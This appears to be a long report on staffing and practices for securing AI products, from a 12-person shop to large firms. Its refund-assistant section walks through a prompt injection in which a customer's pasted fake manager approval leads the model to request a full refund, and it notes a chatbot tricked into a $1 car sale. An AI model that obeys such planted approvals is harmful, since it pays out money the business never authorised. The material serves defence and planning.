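In the British figures, only 18% of businesses had audited their cybersecurity vulnerabilities in the past year, and 13% had commissioned or run a penetration test. Of the businesses that did audits, 47% of small ones used only outside contractors, while 57% of large ones used both contractors and their own staff. If small firms treat AI the same way, many will depend on what a contractor thinks to test. A contractor who checks only the network and passwords will not find that the shop's AI assistant accepts a manager's approval that someone has pasted in.

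A company that had only read a supplier's security certificate could also answer yes to the Forum's question, so the 64% figure doesn't show how many firms comparable to the 12-person shop attacked their own product before releasing it.

### Which skills are missing?

Knowledge of machine learning is much more common than knowledge of how to attack it. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of participants reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security, and 29% of attacks on machine learning. Participants who knew about attacks were more worried about them, and their organisations had more defences (p = 0.0024). This knowledge may lead organisations to add defences, or organisations that already take attacks seriously may hire people who know about them.

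Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, looked at what sort of background goes with concern. They gave a ten-minute online survey to 12 professionals, whom they had recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. They began with five hypotheses:

- A background in security, machine learning or privacy influences concern about attacks on machine learning.
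- Professionals learn about these attacks through capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.
- Companies' current security policies deal properly with these attacks.
- Non-technical factors such as ethics and money affect whether companies adopt defences.
- Technical factors such as accuracy and speed also affect adoption.

The first hypothesis was only partly supported. Participants with education or work experience in security were more concerned, as were those with education in privacy, but those with a background in machine learning were not. The researchers found no support for the second or third hypothesis. No participant mentioned the contests as a source of learning, and five of the 12 had encountered security weaknesses in machine-learning projects at work. Answers were consistent with the last two hypotheses. About two-thirds of participants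 thought that security measures could affect a model's accuracy, and participants rated ethics above convenience and money.

With only 12 participants, these results are only suggestive. The researchers ran six tests on participants' backgrounds, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. The simplest correction for this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only the result for education in privacy (p = 0.001) falls below that. The study does not compare organisations by size.

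Its second half involved 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Almost all had played capture-the-flag contests before. Nine had learned about attacks on websites that way, but only one had learned about attacks on machine learning. The researchers built two exercises. In one, players had to corrupt a bakery chatbot's training data until it mistook one product for another. Afterwards, more students saw a connection between machine learning and security. Such exercises are therefore a plausible form of training for a small team, but the researchers measured opinions, not whether anyone got better at securing a system.

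Larger surveys also find a shortage of skills. *More than one-third of tech professionals report AI skills shortage* (Alger, 2024) describes an earlier O'Reilly survey in which 33.9% of technology professionals reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly on prompt injection. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), a shortage of talent was the most common barrier, at 39%. Yet only 11% of the security professionals in O'Reilly's 2026 survey counted prompt injection among their main concerns, while 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools. Loukides considers the 11% too low. The figure may partly reflect who answered, since prompt injection is more pressing for teams that build assistants than for teams that supervise employees' use of chatbots.

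Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, reports that PwC asked 3,934 business and technology leaders which cyber threats they felt their companies were least ready for, and attacks on AI systems came first.

The British survey went to the person most responsible for cybersecurity in each organisation, and these respondents' job titles are the closest evidence on how skills vary by size. In micro businesses, the respondent was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, and only 3% had an IT role. In small businesses, the most common title was general office manager, at 26%. In large businesses, 39% were IT directors or other IT staff. The government warns that these titles show who completed the survey, not which posts exist. Still, an office manager is unlikely to know how a returns policy or a gift message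 can carry instructions to a model.

### Why the surveys disagree

The reported share of organisations with an AI policy depends heavily on the survey. O'Reilly found that nearly three in four have "rules for AI use", while Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) puts the share with a formal policy at 37%. O'Reilly's description is looser and the two surveys reached different people, so neither figure applies to all organisations.

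Surveys of security professionals also exclude most small firms, because those firms employ no security professionals to answer them. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), explains that leaving out such organisations misrepresents the business population, since they form the overwhelming majority of it. It also criticises surveys that use only online answers or partly representative samples. The British survey avoids these problems, but it counts every business with 250 or more employees as large, so the firm with 300 developers and the firm with 3,000 fall in the same band. The World Economic Forum counts every organisation with up to 1,000 employees as small, which puts the 12-person shop in the same band as the firm with 300 developers.

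Many of the remaining surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Netskope (2026), whose products control how employees use cloud and AI services, reports that 73% of organisations have deployed AI tools but only 7% have governance that enforces policy in real time. It calls the difference a 66-point deficit. The second measure is harder to meet, because an organisation with one approved chatbot has deployed AI, but one with written rules and a monthly check does not enforce policy in real time. Real-time enforcement is also close to what Netskope sells. O'Reilly has a similar but weaker interest, since it sells technical training and its survey covers skills gaps.

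Self-reporting probably makes security practices look better than they are. The security training organisation SANS found that leaders described their governance of AI as more mature than it was in practice. An outside tester could check such claims by attacking a sample of products, but that would cost far more than a questionnaire. Companies might also refuse to take part, as two multinationals refused even an interview with Bieringer and colleagues.

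For a development team, the most serious gap in these surveys is that they mostly cover using AI rather than building products with it. A company whose staff summarise emails with a chatbot and a company that sells an agent with access to bank accounts can both report that they have adopted AI. One small British business described its only AI as a very restricted chatbot on its website, much like the shop's assistant without the refund tool. The published percentages do not separate firms like this from firms whose staff only use AI in their own work.

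Nobody appears to have published figures by organisation size on how many teams attack their own AI products before release, how often they repeat the tests, or whether they limit what the model can do. A survey could first ask whether the organisation builds, hosts or trains a model and what actions the system can take, then ask when it last ran a hostile test and what job the tester held. The survey would have to reach firms with no security staff, as the British survey does by interviewing whoever is most responsible for security, even if that person also manages the office.

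## What should a team with no security staff do first?

A firm with little time for security can protect itself most easily by building less. CSET advises small and medium enterprises to match limited resources with a limited scope. That means using a hosted AI service where possible and giving the application access only to the data and actions it needs. Running a pilot and then releasing in stages limits how many people encounter any fault. CSET's three priorities for protection are to control the firm's data, protect its infrastructure and test the model.

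CSET wrote for firms adopting AI, so a firm that builds its own AI product needs a little more. The programme below is for a small application builder starting from nothing. It begins with the steps that others depend on, followed by those that prevent the largest losses, though no study has tested this order.

1. Name one owner.
2. List the models, data and keys.
3. Protect accounts and secrets.
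4. Limit what the model can read and do.
5. Require a person's approval for costly actions.
6. Separate the test system from the live one.
7. Pin and check dependencies and downloaded models.
8. Keep logs.
9. Write a one-page incident plan.

If the system is already live and can spend money, steps 4 and 5 should come first, because one developer can probably add a refund limit in an afternoon.

Most of the first security work is ordinary engineering. Eleanor Saitta, who advises start-ups, writes in Systems Structure's *How to Organize an Engineering Team So Security Work Happens* that basic engineering makes up at least two-thirds of the initial work planned for clients. Saitta suggests a minimum budget of about $200 per employee per month for IT and development tools, or $2,400 a month for 12 people. Saitta thinks a full security programme can usually wait until a company has about ten engineers,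 but that a start-up should do what is necessary to protect other people's data and money before then.

### Owner, list and accounts

The assistant's owner is one named person who decides how it is set up and can switch it off without asking anyone. CSET expects this job to go to an existing leader, who will probably also handle risk and compliance. CoSAI wants one accountable party for each activity, because teams without a clear owner tend to blame one another during an incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's one-page list for small firms, *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), suggests asking whoever looks after a website how quickly they would notice a break-in and whether they could restore a recent backup. The shop can ask the assistant's owner the same questions about the assistant.

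The list needs a row for each model, data source, tool and key, showing who supplies it, what it can access and who can change it. The shop's list would include the hosted model, the order database, the help pages, the refund tool, and the keys for the model supplier and the payment company. It should also cover AI tools that employees use for their own work. CSET cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 80% of AI users at small and medium firms brought their own tools.

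An attacker can get into a company through a tool that one employee uses. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed a break-in that began at Context.ai, a small AI tool that a Vercel employee used. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker went from there to the employee's Google work account, then to the employee's Vercel account, and finally to some customers' environment variables, the settings where applications often store keys and passwords. The attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive.

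The shop should turn on two-factor authentication for email, the cloud account, the code repository, the model supplier and the payment company, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. It should keep keys in the hosting company's protected storage, never in the source code or the system prompt. Each application should have its own key, so that the owner can replace one key without stopping the other applications. Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project does not make a stolen key harmless, because the key may still open other systems until somebody replaces it.

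### Limits outside the model

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why filtering out hostile messages before they reach the model is not enough. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Filters for known phrases fail because attackers can reword a request endlessly. Like OWASP, David C therefore recommends putting the safeguards in ordinary software. If a firm cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

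David C also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. To follow this rule, the shop's software would take the customer's identity from the login and add it to every database query. If an injected message makes the model request another customer's order, the database returns nothing.

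Customers can normally request refunds but not issue them, so a strict reading of the rule would let the assistant only file refund requests. Any automatic refund is an exception the shop makes to save time. CSET would probably prefer the strict version, since it advises against giving AI sole authority over decisions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), in guidance written with international partners, recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks and introducing them gradually. In July 2026 it also recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

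The check on refunds has to sit between the model and the payment company. AWS sells a gateway for this purpose, which it says blocks every tool call that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John can process refunds, and only of $500 or less. Such rules need testing like any other code. The code in the example requires an amount below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500, which the stated policy allows. It also checks each refund separately, so it would not stop hundreds of small ones in John's name. The shop does not need to buy a gateway, because its developer can write a similar check into the code that pays refunds.

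### One hostile message at the 12-person shop

Suppose a customer has bought a £60 kettle, which arrived in perfect condition. (All the amounts in this example are illustrative.) The customer writes that it is broken and pastes in a fake note from a manager approving a full refund without a return. The message then goes through four steps:

1. The shop's software identifies the customer from the login and adds the order, the returns policy and the system prompt to the message.
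2. The model treats the fake note as a real approval.
3. The model produces a request to refund the order in full.
4. The shop's software checks the request against fixed rules, which nothing in the message can change.

The injection has succeeded by step 3. In step 4, the software confirms that the order belongs to this customer and that the refund is no larger than the price paid. The request passes both checks, so the loss depends on the shop's limits.

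The table covers the overnight attack from 500 accounts, each with a £60 order, on the assumption that the attacker knows the limits, can ask for partial refunds and takes as much as possible.

| Refunds that need a person's approval | Paid automatically overnight | Loss before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 refunds of £60 | £30,000 |
| Any refund above £25 | 500 refunds of £25 | £12,500 |
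| Any refund that would take the total above £500 in 24 hours | 8 refunds of £60 and one of £20 | £500 |
| Both of these | 20 refunds of £25 | £500 |

The cap on the total provides most of the protection, because an attacker can get round a limit on single refunds by making many small requests. The £25 limit still helps against attackers who do not know about it, since all their £60 requests would go to a person.

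If the cap on the total were the only limit, 491 requests would be waiting for approval in the morning. If the reviewer wrongly approved 2% of them, the shop would pay about ten more refunds, bringing the total loss to about £1,100. If the reviewer approved everything without looking, the shop would lose almost the full £30,000. The reviewer should see the order, the customer's photo of the damage and the account's past refunds. A summary written by the model is not enough, because the attacker's text may have influenced it. A queue of 491 requests is also an obvious warning at a shop that usually has ten, and the owner can switch off the refund tool before reviewing any requests.

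In a longer attack, the loss through automatic refunds is at most the 24-hour cap multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. With a £500 cap, that is £1,500 over a three-day bank-holiday weekend. This limit holds only if the software totals refunds over a rolling 24 hours and adds each refund to the total before paying it. If the total reset at midnight, an attacker could take £500 just before and another £500 just after. Hundreds of simultaneous requests could also be approved while the total was still zero if the software added refunds only after paying them.

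The shop should set the cap using its own records. If legitimate refunds reach £300 on a busy day, a £500 cap will rarely delay anyone, but if they reach £2,000, most customers will have to wait for a person. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose, leaving honest customers to wait until morning.

A refund cap does not prevent every kind of harm an assistant can cause a business. CoSAI mentions a customer who, without using any payment tool, got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. The shop would need a separate rule to prevent this, such as taking every price from its catalogue at checkout.

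### Environments, dependencies and logs

The test system is a second copy of the assistant that uses invented customers, its own keys and the payment company's test mode. The developer can attack it without paying real refunds, and a test key that leaks from a laptop does not give access to the live order database.

Most software relies on free packages that other people maintain. Unless the developer pins a package, or fixes the exact version to use, a new build may download the newest version. On 24 March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets applications call models from many suppliers. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack, found that one version appeared at 10:52 UTC; both were gone by 20:15. An advisory circulated by Openwall (2026) describes code that stole credentials and installed a backdoor. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain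 Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, relays LiteLLM's statement that customers running its official packaged image were unaffected because that image pinned its dependencies.

LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a tool in their own security scanning, so a team should pin its scanners too. But a pinned package also misses security fixes until somebody updates it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends automatic updates for employees' computers and phones. For the assistant's packages, though, a small team is better off choosing each update deliberately and running its tests before release, moving faster when a fix is urgent. If the shop downloads a model, it should pin the version and compare the file's hash with the publisher's. It should also choose a file format that holds only weights, because some older formats can run code as they load.

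The owner can use logs to work out what an attacker did. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls are especially worth watching, because attackers usually have to refine their wording and may reveal themselves before they succeed. At the shop, ten rejected refund requests from one account within an hour could trigger an email to the owner. The logs will contain personal details, so the shop should restrict who can read them and delete them after a set period.

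### The incident plan

A colleague who did not build the assistant should be able to follow the plan at midnight. It should start with phone numbers for the owner and a deputy, then explain how to switch off the refund tool and give customers a contact form instead. The next steps are to save the logs, replace the keys, and contact the model supplier, the payment company and, if personal data has leaked, the regulator. In advice on agents reprinted by New Business, the NCSC says plans should cover failures, misuse and loss of control. CoSAI requires that people be able to intervene immediately in any autonomous agent. The shop should try the off switch in its test system before an incident.

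CSET argues that small firms have some advantages. Their leaders can see more of what is going on, tend to know their staff and customers personally, and can change a system quickly. At the shop, the developer who reads the complaints can also edit the system prompt, so a strange run of refunds could lead to a new rule the same day. CSET offers no measurements to support this, and the shop can react quickly only when someone is awake to notice the problem, so overnight it depends on its cap.

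### What to check before relying on a supplier

A team that uses a hosted model still has to secure everything except the model and the servers that run it. For the text that goes into the model, CoSAI assigns responsibility for the system prompt and what users type to the customer, for retrieved documents to the customer and the platform jointly, and for built-in safety instructions to the model provider. Microsoft notes that suppliers may offer some protections as settings, so the team has to check that they are on.

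The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice for small businesses covers most of the contractual points in the table, and CoSAI's list of evidence covers the technical ones. The shop needs the notice in the last row so that it can rerun its regression suite in time.

| What to check | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Whether the supplier trains models on customers' messages | Terms and account settings, which may differ between subscriptions |
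| Who owns the data and where the supplier stores it | Terms and privacy policy |
| How soon the supplier reports a breach, and what uptime it guarantees | Contract |
| How the supplier tested the model against attacks, and which weaknesses remain | Red-team results and the model card, a summary of a model's uses and limits |
| Whether anyone independent has examined the service | Summary of a penetration test, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor assesses whether controls worked over a period |
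| Whether the supplier gives notice before changing or withdrawing a model | Terms and version policy |

A 12-person firm can rarely negotiate with a large supplier, but it can choose another one or send it less data.

Test results are useful only if they cover the model version the shop uses and attacks like those it faces. A low success rate for jailbreaks about weapons is poor evidence of how the model handles fake refund approvals. An audit of the supplier will not cover the shop's own settings, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* tells auditors to confirm that customers do not rely solely on their providers' audits. CSET advises firms to verify a supplier's claims with their own tests, under both realistic and stressed conditions. The shop's developer could start by writing 20 hostile messages, trying them on the test system and adding the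 successful ones to the regression suite.

CSET also suggests bringing in outside experts to help with these assessments. An outside tester is most worth the fee when the firm could not survive the worst outcome, when the system handles sensitive material such as health records, or when a customer insists on independent results. Otherwise, a small firm should spend its money on limits first. The shop should already assume that prompt injection works, so the tester's time is better spent trying to get past the refund cap or read another customer's orders.

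### Do hosted services concentrate the risk?

If thousands of small firms rely on the same few suppliers, one break-in can expose them all. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Drift connected to its customers' other systems using OAuth tokens, digital passes that let one application use another without a password. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, attackers had got into Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub as early as March. They later reached Drift's cloud systems and obtained the tokens.

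*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers then exported large amounts of data, between 8 and 18 August, from companies' accounts at Salesforce, where many firms keep customer records. They searched the data for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and told Drift's customers to treat every connected token as potentially compromised. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

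The attack failed at Okta but succeeded at Zscaler, both large security companies. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the stolen token did not work because Okta had set its Salesforce account to accept requests only from approved network addresses. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July but had left its token active. The attackers took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases, even though Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire.

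Hosted services concentrate risk, and checking a supplier's documents gives limited protection against it. But this is not a strong reason for a small firm to run its own model. Drift's customers had given it access to their customer records, and the attackers used that access. A support assistant needs such access wherever its model runs. A firm that hosts a model also has to secure the server, and it still depends on outside packages such as LiteLLM. The incident does not show which choice is safer overall, because there is no comparison with firms that ran everything themselves.

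The shop can copy only part of Okta's defence. Okta put significant effort into its address restrictions and found that many suppliers do not offer them. But the shop can, at no cost, delete a token on the day it stops using a service and give each supplier access only to the records it needs. It should also set a second daily refund limit at the payment company, if one is available, because someone who steals the payment key can bypass the shop's software and the refund cap in it.

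## How many security people does an AI development team need?

Nobody appears to have counted the security staff of AI development teams across companies. The closest evidence comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a study begun in 2008 of companies' software security programmes. Its medians work out at about one full-time specialist for 50 developers, seven for 300 and 21 for 3,000. These figures show how many specialists companies with security programmes have, not how many are enough, and they cover software in general rather than AI.

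### What BSIMM measures

BSIMM is a maturity model, which means it rates how well established an organisation's practices are. It lists what its researchers have seen companies do, whereas many maturity models list what organisations should do. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) reports that the researchers started with nine companies known for effective programmes and had data on 130 by 2023, including Bank of America, Lenovo and Johnson & Johnson. Black Duck, which publishes the study, sells software security products and services.

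Assessors interview a company's staff and give credit for each security activity that the company performs widely and thoroughly enough. The 2023 edition has 126 activities, such as hiring outside penetration testers and making code review mandatory. A company's score is the number of activities it gets credit for. A high score means that a company does a lot of security work, but its products may still be easy to break into.

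The staffing figures count each company's software security group, the full-time staff who secure the software the company builds. They exclude people who only protect the office network, so total security headcount is usually higher. All 130 companies had such a group, so the data include no companies without one for comparison.

### How the ratio has changed

In the first edition, in 2009, companies averaged 1.13 specialists per 100 developers. McGraw, in *You Really Need a Software Security Group*, reported the same average after the study had grown to 26 companies. For later editions, Global Security Mag's *BSIMM3 Release Doubles Software Security Measurement Data and Includes Measurements Over Time* gives about two per 100 for 42 companies, and ADTmag's *BSIMM-V* (2013) gives 1.4 for 67. By 2023 the average had reached 3.87.

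That average treats all companies equally, so one with 25 developers counts as much as one with 30,000. Dividing all the specialists by all the developers, using Black Duck's totals, gives the much lower figure in the last column.

| Edition | Companies | Developers per company | Average of the companies' ratios (per 100) | All specialists divided by all developers (per 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
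| BSIMM1 (2009) | 9 | 7,550 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| BSIMM10 | 122 | 3,840 | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| BSIMM13 | 130 | 3,146 | 3.01 | 0.82 |
| BSIMM14 (2023) | 130 | 2,059 | 3.87 | 1.33 |

Part of the rise comes from changes in which companies took part. The average participant had far fewer developers in 2023 than in 2009, and companies with fewer developers have higher ratios of security staff to developers. In the last edition alone, 23 companies left and 23 joined, and the total number of developers fell by about a third. One company employed 892 specialists, a quarter of the total in the 2023 data. Companies may well have hired more security staff relative to developers, but these totals cannot show how many more.

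The 2023 BSIMM figures are still the best basis for a calculation, despite two newer editions. For BSIMM15, Black Duck (2025) reported fewer companies, 121, but the same rounded totals of 11,100 security professionals and 270,000 developers, which it probably carried over from 2023. The 11,100 also includes about 7,500 security champions, who have other jobs, so dividing it by the number of developers would make full-time security staffing look three times as high as it was. For BSIMM16, Black Duck (2026) reported 111 companies and 223,700 developers but did not give the number of security staff.

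### Why smaller companies have higher ratios

Black Duck splits the 2023 figures at 700 developers, the median for the whole group. A company below that line may still be large. An insurer with 300 developers, for example, may employ thousands of other people.

| Specialists per 100 developers | Average | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 700 developers (64 companies) | 6.19 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 51.43 |
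| 700 or more developers (66 companies) | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 14.87 |
| All 130 companies | 3.87 | 1.38 | 0.02 | 51.43 |

Some of the difference is arithmetic. The smallest group in the data had one person, which is 4 per 100 developers in an organisation with 25 developers and 0.4 per 100 in one with 250.

Some security work, like testing the assistant, also takes about the same effort at a company of any size, so it takes less effort per developer at a larger one. Large companies can also pass some of the work to security champions. Some large companies may instead leave much of their software unchecked. The lowest ratio, 0.02 specialists per 100 developers, is one specialist for every 5,000 developers. Black Duck does not test any of these explanations.

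The averages are more than twice the medians because a few companies have very high ratios. The highest has about one specialist for every two developers. Without the ten highest ratios, the average for all companies falls from 3.87 to 2.09 specialists per 100 developers, which means that those ten averaged about 25. They have little effect on the median, which is the ratio of the company in the middle. Security vendors such as Imperva and SonicWall took part in the study and might be expected to employ many specialists, but Black Duck does not identify the outliers.

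### Applying the figures

The median is the better guide to what is typical. At the median of 2.33 security people per 100 developers, a company with 300 developers would have about seven (300 × 2.33 ÷ 100).

| Developers | Specialists at the median ratio | Specialists at the average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 7.0 | 18.6 |
| 3,000 | 20.7 | 48.3 |

These results are less precise than they look. The medians give 16 specialists to a company with 699 developers but five to a company with 700. This drop is an artefact of dividing the data into only two groups. With the median for all 130 companies, the firm with 300 developers would need four specialists instead of seven. Between four and seven is typical for a firm of that size, though the lowest ratio in its group would give it just one.

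The 12-person shop is smaller than any company in the BSIMM data, where the smallest had 25 developers. Applying the median ratio to 12 developers gives 0.28 of a full-time job, or about a day and a half a week, but most of the shop's employees probably aren't developers. A day a week might be a sensible amount of time for the assistant's owner to spend on security once the first protections are in place, but the BSIMM data doesn't support that figure. At the median ratio, a company reaches one full-time specialist at about 43 developers.

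A ratio for the whole company is also a poor way to staff one AI team within it. If eight of the largest firm's 3,000 developers maintain the refund assistant, their proportional share of the 21 specialists' time is about two hours a week, which is very little for a system that pays money to the public. The team that maintains a search tool for the staff handbook might need less than its share. Black Duck advises companies to consider the number of applications they have as well as the number of developers. For AI systems, it makes sense to also consider what each system can read and do.

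### Can a small company do without a security group?

Contributors to two rival maturity models argued about this on a public mailing list in March 2009, soon after BSIMM appeared. Sammy Migues, who worked on BSIMM, had cited the clearing company DTCC as evidence that the activities work. DTCC's head of security credited early security controls with nearly $2 million in productivity gains on $150 million of development spending, or about 1.3%.

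Chandra (2009), in *Positive impact of an SSG*, replied that the gains came from the controls, regardless of who carried them out. Chandra argued that maintaining a dedicated group is not cost-effective for 95% of the organisations that build software. Chandra's own model, SAMM, therefore lists the security functions an organisation needs without specifying who should perform them.

In *Positive impact of an SSG*, Migues (2009) called the 95% a guess and answered that every organisation that wants to succeed can afford to have someone in charge of success, but noted that this was only an opinion. Chandra replied that having someone in charge is different from having a dedicated group. Chandra also objected more broadly that BSIMM came from nine huge companies with the largest security budgets, and that a smaller firm copying them would not consider how much spending its own risks justified.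 Migues answered that BSIMM's advice is to start from one's own goals and choose activities to suit them.

Chandra and Migues disagreed less about small firms than it seemed. If a specialist earns as much as everyone else, hiring one would take about a twelfth of the 12-person shop's payroll, and that specialist would have only one assistant to look after. At the firm with 3,000 developers, 21 specialists add only 0.7% to the technical staff. Chandra is right that the shop should not create a security group, but it does need the person Migues describes, and the assistant's owner can fill that role.

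McGraw's reason for wanting a security group applies even to a firm that cannot afford one. McGraw writes that in companies without a group, developers refer security questions to the network security staff, who say that the developers should write better code, and nobody does the work. The assistant's owner prevents this at the shop, but one person could not review every team's changes at the firm with 300 developers.

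Neither side had data on small companies. Only one of McGraw's 26 companies had fewer than 100 developers, and its security group had no members. Chandra's model has since gained its own benchmark, but OWASP SAMM reports that it contains only 30 assessments, mostly of multinationals, and that the average score probably does not represent smaller firms. Nobody has therefore properly tested the 95% figure.

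### Security champions

A security champion is a developer or tester who takes on security duties in a product team without joining the software security group. The group trains the champions and answers their harder questions. At the firm with 300 developers, the champion on the team working on the assistant might notice that a colleague has given the model a new tool for changing delivery addresses, and ask for it to be checked before release.

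In 2023, 80 of the 130 companies had champions. Those companies had a median of 40 champions each and an average of 93. Black Duck calculated that companies with champions scored 25% higher than those without, a difference of 13 activities. In the highest-scoring group, 88% of companies had a champions programme, compared with 38% in the lowest-scoring group, though the report elsewhere gives these figures as more than 80% and 20% without explaining the difference. Black Duck found a similar pattern in an earlier edition, BSIMM11, where 13 of the 15 highest-scoring companies had champions, with an average of 269 people.

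None of this proves that champions improve security, and Black Duck says it lacks the data to tell cause from effect. Older programmes have higher scores and are more likely to have champions, so a programme's age could explain both. The scoring method also creates some of the link, because three of the 126 activities are creating a champions programme, training its members and finding new ones. A company with champions can therefore gain up to three of those 13 extra activities from the champions programme itself.

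Champions are much less common at companies with fewer developers. The median company with 700 or more developers had two champions per 100 developers, which would mean 60 champions at the firm with 3,000. Among companies with fewer than 700 developers, the median was 0.1 per 100, so about half of them had practically none. In the newer data from Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of 121 companies (55%) had created or expanded a champions programme.

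The firm with 300 developers could still gain from a security champions programme. If it has 30 product teams and one champion in each spends half a day a week on security, the champions supply as much time as three full-time specialists. The firm loses the same amount of time for product work, and a champion whose manager never allows the half-day adds no security time. The 12-person shop has only one product team, so the assistant's owner is already the champion.

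### Which roles does AI add?

*AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* (Geller, 2026) describes a new tracker of job openings from the training company SANS. Businesses in the tracker are looking for hundreds of specialists to protect their models, agents and other AI applications. Some of the jobs involve attacking AI systems. Others involve governance, which means deciding which AI tools a company may use and for what. Still others involve managing AI tools in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks.

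Hundreds of openings are few compared with the number of companies that build AI products, so most companies must be assigning this work to existing staff or leaving it undone. Black Duck reports in its summary of BSIMM16 that leading companies add AI to their existing security programmes and apply familiar controls, such as design reviews. The table suggests how the three firms could do the same, although no study has compared such arrangements.

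| Work | 12 people | 300 developers | 3,000 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking the assistant before release | The developer who built it | A specialist who has learned prompt injection | A full-time tester of AI systems |
| Limiting what the model can read and do | The same developer | The product team, with a specialist's review | A security engineer who covers several AI teams |
| Approving AI tools and suppliers | The assistant's owner | The head of the security group | A governance specialist, with the lawyers |
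| Watching for attacks | Automatic alerts to the owner | Operations staff or an outside company | The SOC |

Companies can train people for most of these roles. McGraw advises turning developers into security specialists and warns against starting with network security staff, who would have to learn how software is built. SANS maps routes into AI security from traditional security careers. Both can be right because the jobs differ. Limiting a model's tools, as the refund cap does, means writing and reviewing code, so a developer already has some of the skills. Someone who has spent years investigating alerts is better prepared to spot an attacker in the assistant's logs. Either would still have to learn how attacks on models work, which surveys suggest few practitioners know.

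Demand for security staff in general is growing, particularly for experienced people. An analysis by the AI Workforce Consortium, which Cisco founded, found that advertised cybersecurity jobs in the G7 countries rose by 9.5% over the six months to March 2026 (Coker, 2026, *Hiring for the AI Era*). Employers asked for AI skills in 28.5% of the advertisements. Advertisements for senior roles grew by 65% and those for junior roles by 5.9%. In a July 2026 survey by the professional body ISC2, 56% of security professionals said AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year.

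Job advertisements don't show how many people were hired, and some companies are cutting security staff. Jeff Combs, a recruitment consultant, told Coker that a "staggering" number of security professionals had been laid off over three years, many of them by companies that wanted the money for AI. Even so, the figures are bad news for a mid-sized firm. Its first AI security hire will have no senior colleague to ask, so the firm will probably want someone experienced and will be competing with large companies for that person. Training a developer it already employs may be quicker as well as cheaper.

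### Has AI-written code broken the old ratio?

The number of security specialists per 100 developers is a useful measure only if developers produce a fairly steady amount of code. With AI tools, the same 300 developers can release far more code while the ratio stays the same. ReversingLabs, which sells tools for checking code, argues that traditional security programmes were not built for this pace, so software is getting easier to release but harder to check. Jason Schmitt, chief executive of Black Duck, which also sells such tools, says AI-written code can look polished and still hide serious flaws.

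Independent evidence indicates that the workload is rising, though not all of that evidence concerns AI-written code. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that the number of flaws published each month in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, doubled in 2026. Half of the flaws that AI discovered allow an attacker to run code on someone else's machine. The data come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery. AI can find flaws that people wrote years ago, so the doubling doesn't show that AI-written code is worse. But a security team still needs to deal with flaws in the packages it uses, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

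An emergency can also require far more labour than any ratio suggests. The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* describes how Vijay Rayapati, chief executive of the start-up Atomicwork, told about 30 engineers to drop everything and work on security after a series of incidents within 48 hours. At the median ratio, a company with 30 developers would have 0.7 of a specialist, or about 36 weeks of work a year. If all 30 engineers spent one week on security, they would do 30 weeks of work in that week.

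Some teams report absorbing the extra work without hiring. Frederic Bull, the security officer at Gremlin, said in *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* (Zorz, 2026) that the company had processed just over nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff. Bull does not think hiring more people is the answer to risks from AI, and now prefers to hire people with enough experience to notice when an AI tool is confidently wrong.

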